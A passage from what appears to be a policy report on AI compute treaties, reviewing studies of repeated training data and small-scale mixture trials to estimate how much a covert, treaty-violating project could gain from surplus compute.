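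Data scarcity therefore protects a treaty with a high cap only while the hidden project lacks data-efficient methods. Researchers have already published some of these, such as the weight-decay settings of Kim and colleagues and the rewriting recipes that Hugging Face tested, so it is too late to withhold them. Restrictions on research could still delay undiscovered methods. This supports Plan A's concern about the spread of algorithms, but it matters most under the kind of treaty that Plan A rejects, where a fixed cap has to hold back a cheater with a large surplus.

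### Extrapolating from small experiments

All these calculations rely on experiments with models far smaller than those at the frontier. A permitted run that used 33 trillion tokens once, at 20 tokens per parameter, would train a dense model of 1.65 trillion parameters. The table compares that size with the largest models in the main studies of repeated or rewritten text.

| Study | Largest model | Factor to 1.65 trillion |
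|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 190 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 5 billion | 330 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 3 billion | 550 |
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion (361 million in the main grid) | 830 (4,600) |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1,200 |

The gap in compute is even wider. The permitted run would use about 35,000 times the largest budget that Muennighoff and colleagues used, 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

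Small trials can mislead even when the model is the right size. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, studied how developers decide what share of a scarce, high-quality source to put in the training mixture. The usual approach is to try several mixtures in a short run and use the best one in the full run. But if the full run has T tokens, the scarce source makes up a share h of the mixture and it contains n tokens, the model sees each of them

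T × h / n

times. A trial with a sixteenth of the tokens repeats the source a sixteenth as often. A mixture that means 16 passes in the full run means only one pass in the trial, so the trial gives no warning of the harm from repetition.

The team tested this with models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. The scarce source was either 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, and ordinary web pages made up the rest. For the largest model, the short trial's estimate of the best share of Wikipedia text was off by 0.85. Since a share can't exceed one, the estimate must have been at least 85%, when the full run did best with 15% or less.

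The remedy is to shrink the scarce source by the same factor as the run, which keeps the number of passes the same. For the largest model, the error then fell to 0.10 with Wikipedia text, and from 0.70 to 0.15 with biomedical text. But for the smallest model, matching the passes raised the error on Wikipedia text from 0.25 to 0.55. A developer could also get an error of 0.09 for the largest model without matching the passes, by running trials of two lengths and extending the trend, but that took 19% of the full run's tokens instead of about 6%.

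A hidden project could use the matched trial to choose its mixture. This supports the worked estimate's assumption that a competent state would find a good way to use its surplus. But Zhou and colleagues kept the model at full size in every trial, so their method reduces the compute needed for a test only in proportion to the cut in training text. It also does not show how to extrapolate from a small model to a large one.

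Matching the number of passes is not enough for a small trial to predict a larger run. In Chai and Xiong's formula, the harm from repetition depends on the number of repeats multiplied by the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. A trial that trains a full-sized model on a sixteenth of the text has the right number of passes, but its ratio is 16 times too high. Shrinking the model by the same factor as the text keeps both the same. When Chai and Xiong scaled models and web text together, the best number of epochs hardly changed. This is the best reason to think that the turning point in the worked estimate will be roughly right for much larger runs.

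The size of the penalty is less certain. The formula predicted about three times the harm that Muennighoff and colleagues measured in their 8.7-billion-parameter model. If it exaggerates as much for large models with strong weight decay, the value of a tenfold surplus in the four-epoch case rises from 2.3 to about 5. That is probably too high, because part of the exaggeration may come from the lack of weight decay in Chai and Xiong's experiments, which the central estimate already corrects for. Even so, the largest direct test of repetition suggests that the estimate understates the value of covert compute.
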